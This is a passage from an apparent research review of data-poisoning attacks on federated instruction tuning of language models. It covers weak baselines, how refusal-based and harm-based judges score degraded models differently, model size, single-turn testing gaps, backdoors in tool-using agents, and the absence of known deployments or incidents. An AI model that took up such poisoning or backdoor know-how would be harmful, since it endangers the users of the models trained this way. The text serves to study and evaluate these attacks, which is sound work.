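The unattacked models are also weak baselines. They gave unsafe responses to 295 and 176 of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts, for MD-Judge rates of 43.27% and 66.15%. A company would be unlikely to release either as a public assistant. The attacks made these models much worse, but the experiments cannot show how much safety a well-protected product would lose. Tao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above 95% without an attack, is a better baseline for that question.

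Safety tests can also count a model's lost ability to answer properly as a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some of the models had learned to answer multiple-choice or yes/no questions with a single letter or word, and they answered the unsafe requests the same way. Llama Guard 3 classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

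Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests, complies with 30 and answers the other 30 with nonsense. Phrase matching gives a safety rate of 40%, because it counts a reply as safe only if it contains a refusal. If only harmful help counts as unsafe, the rate is 70%. With phrase matching, an attack that only damaged the model's writing could look like an attack on its safety.

This is unlikely to explain Ye and colleagues' main results, because their models' helpfulness scores hardly changed on LMSYS-Chat. It may explain part of the damage in Noh and Baek's federation without safeguards, where the helpfulness score fell by more than half.

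Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that a judge of refusal and a judge of harmfulness disagreed about models trained with general instructions, even though the models' answers were probably coherent. The results also depended on when training stopped. Safety generally worsened during the first two passes through the data and then improved, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they had begun.

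They recommend choosing training settings by performance on the intended task, then measuring safety at those settings. For a medical federation, this would mean picking the round with the best medical accuracy on held-out questions and testing safety there, with and without attackers. Ye and colleagues instead trained for a fixed 100 rounds, so their attack might do more or less damage to the version an operator would choose.

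### Larger models and longer conversations

The main safety experiments use models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the first version of their paper, Ye and colleagues acknowledged they had tested only Llama2, but expected their conclusions to hold for other models. Later tests on Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 mostly support those conclusions, though the amount of damage varies.

There is little reason to expect larger models to be safer from poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that size gave no protection in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and they cite earlier work in which larger models were more vulnerable. But they trained their models on pooled data. Dong and colleagues tested a federated attack on LLaMA-33B, but they measured text quality, so their results do not show how model size affects safety in federated training.

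Ye and colleagues also trained and tested their models on single exchanges, whereas people usually talk to an assistant over several turns. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply when the user insists. Single-turn tests would miss this in both attacked and repaired models, so the repair's high scores may overstate how well it works. In models that use tools, a backdoor could cause harmful actions as well as harmful text. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such complex behaviour would need more poisoned examples.

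### Production use and incidents

Companies have used federated learning in products for years. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that Gboard uses it to predict the next word, Apple's Siri to recognise speech, and the Chinese bank WeBank to predict credit risk. None of these uses involves instruction tuning. Both Shejwalkar and colleagues and Mozaffari and colleagues say that deployed applications combined updates by plain averaging, without robust aggregation.

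No public source identifies a company or group of institutions that uses federated instruction tuning in production. The industry work that Ye and colleagues cite consists of software frameworks, which a company can publish without running a federation. Jiang and colleagues found in their 2025 survey that research had focused on whether federated training of language models is feasible, mostly from an academic perspective. Private deployments may exist, since banks and hospitals have little reason to announce how they train internal models.

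There is also no publicly documented attack on such a federation. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because there may have been few federations to attack. An operator could also miss a successful attack, because training on harmful answers can leave a model almost as useful for ordinary tasks as before.
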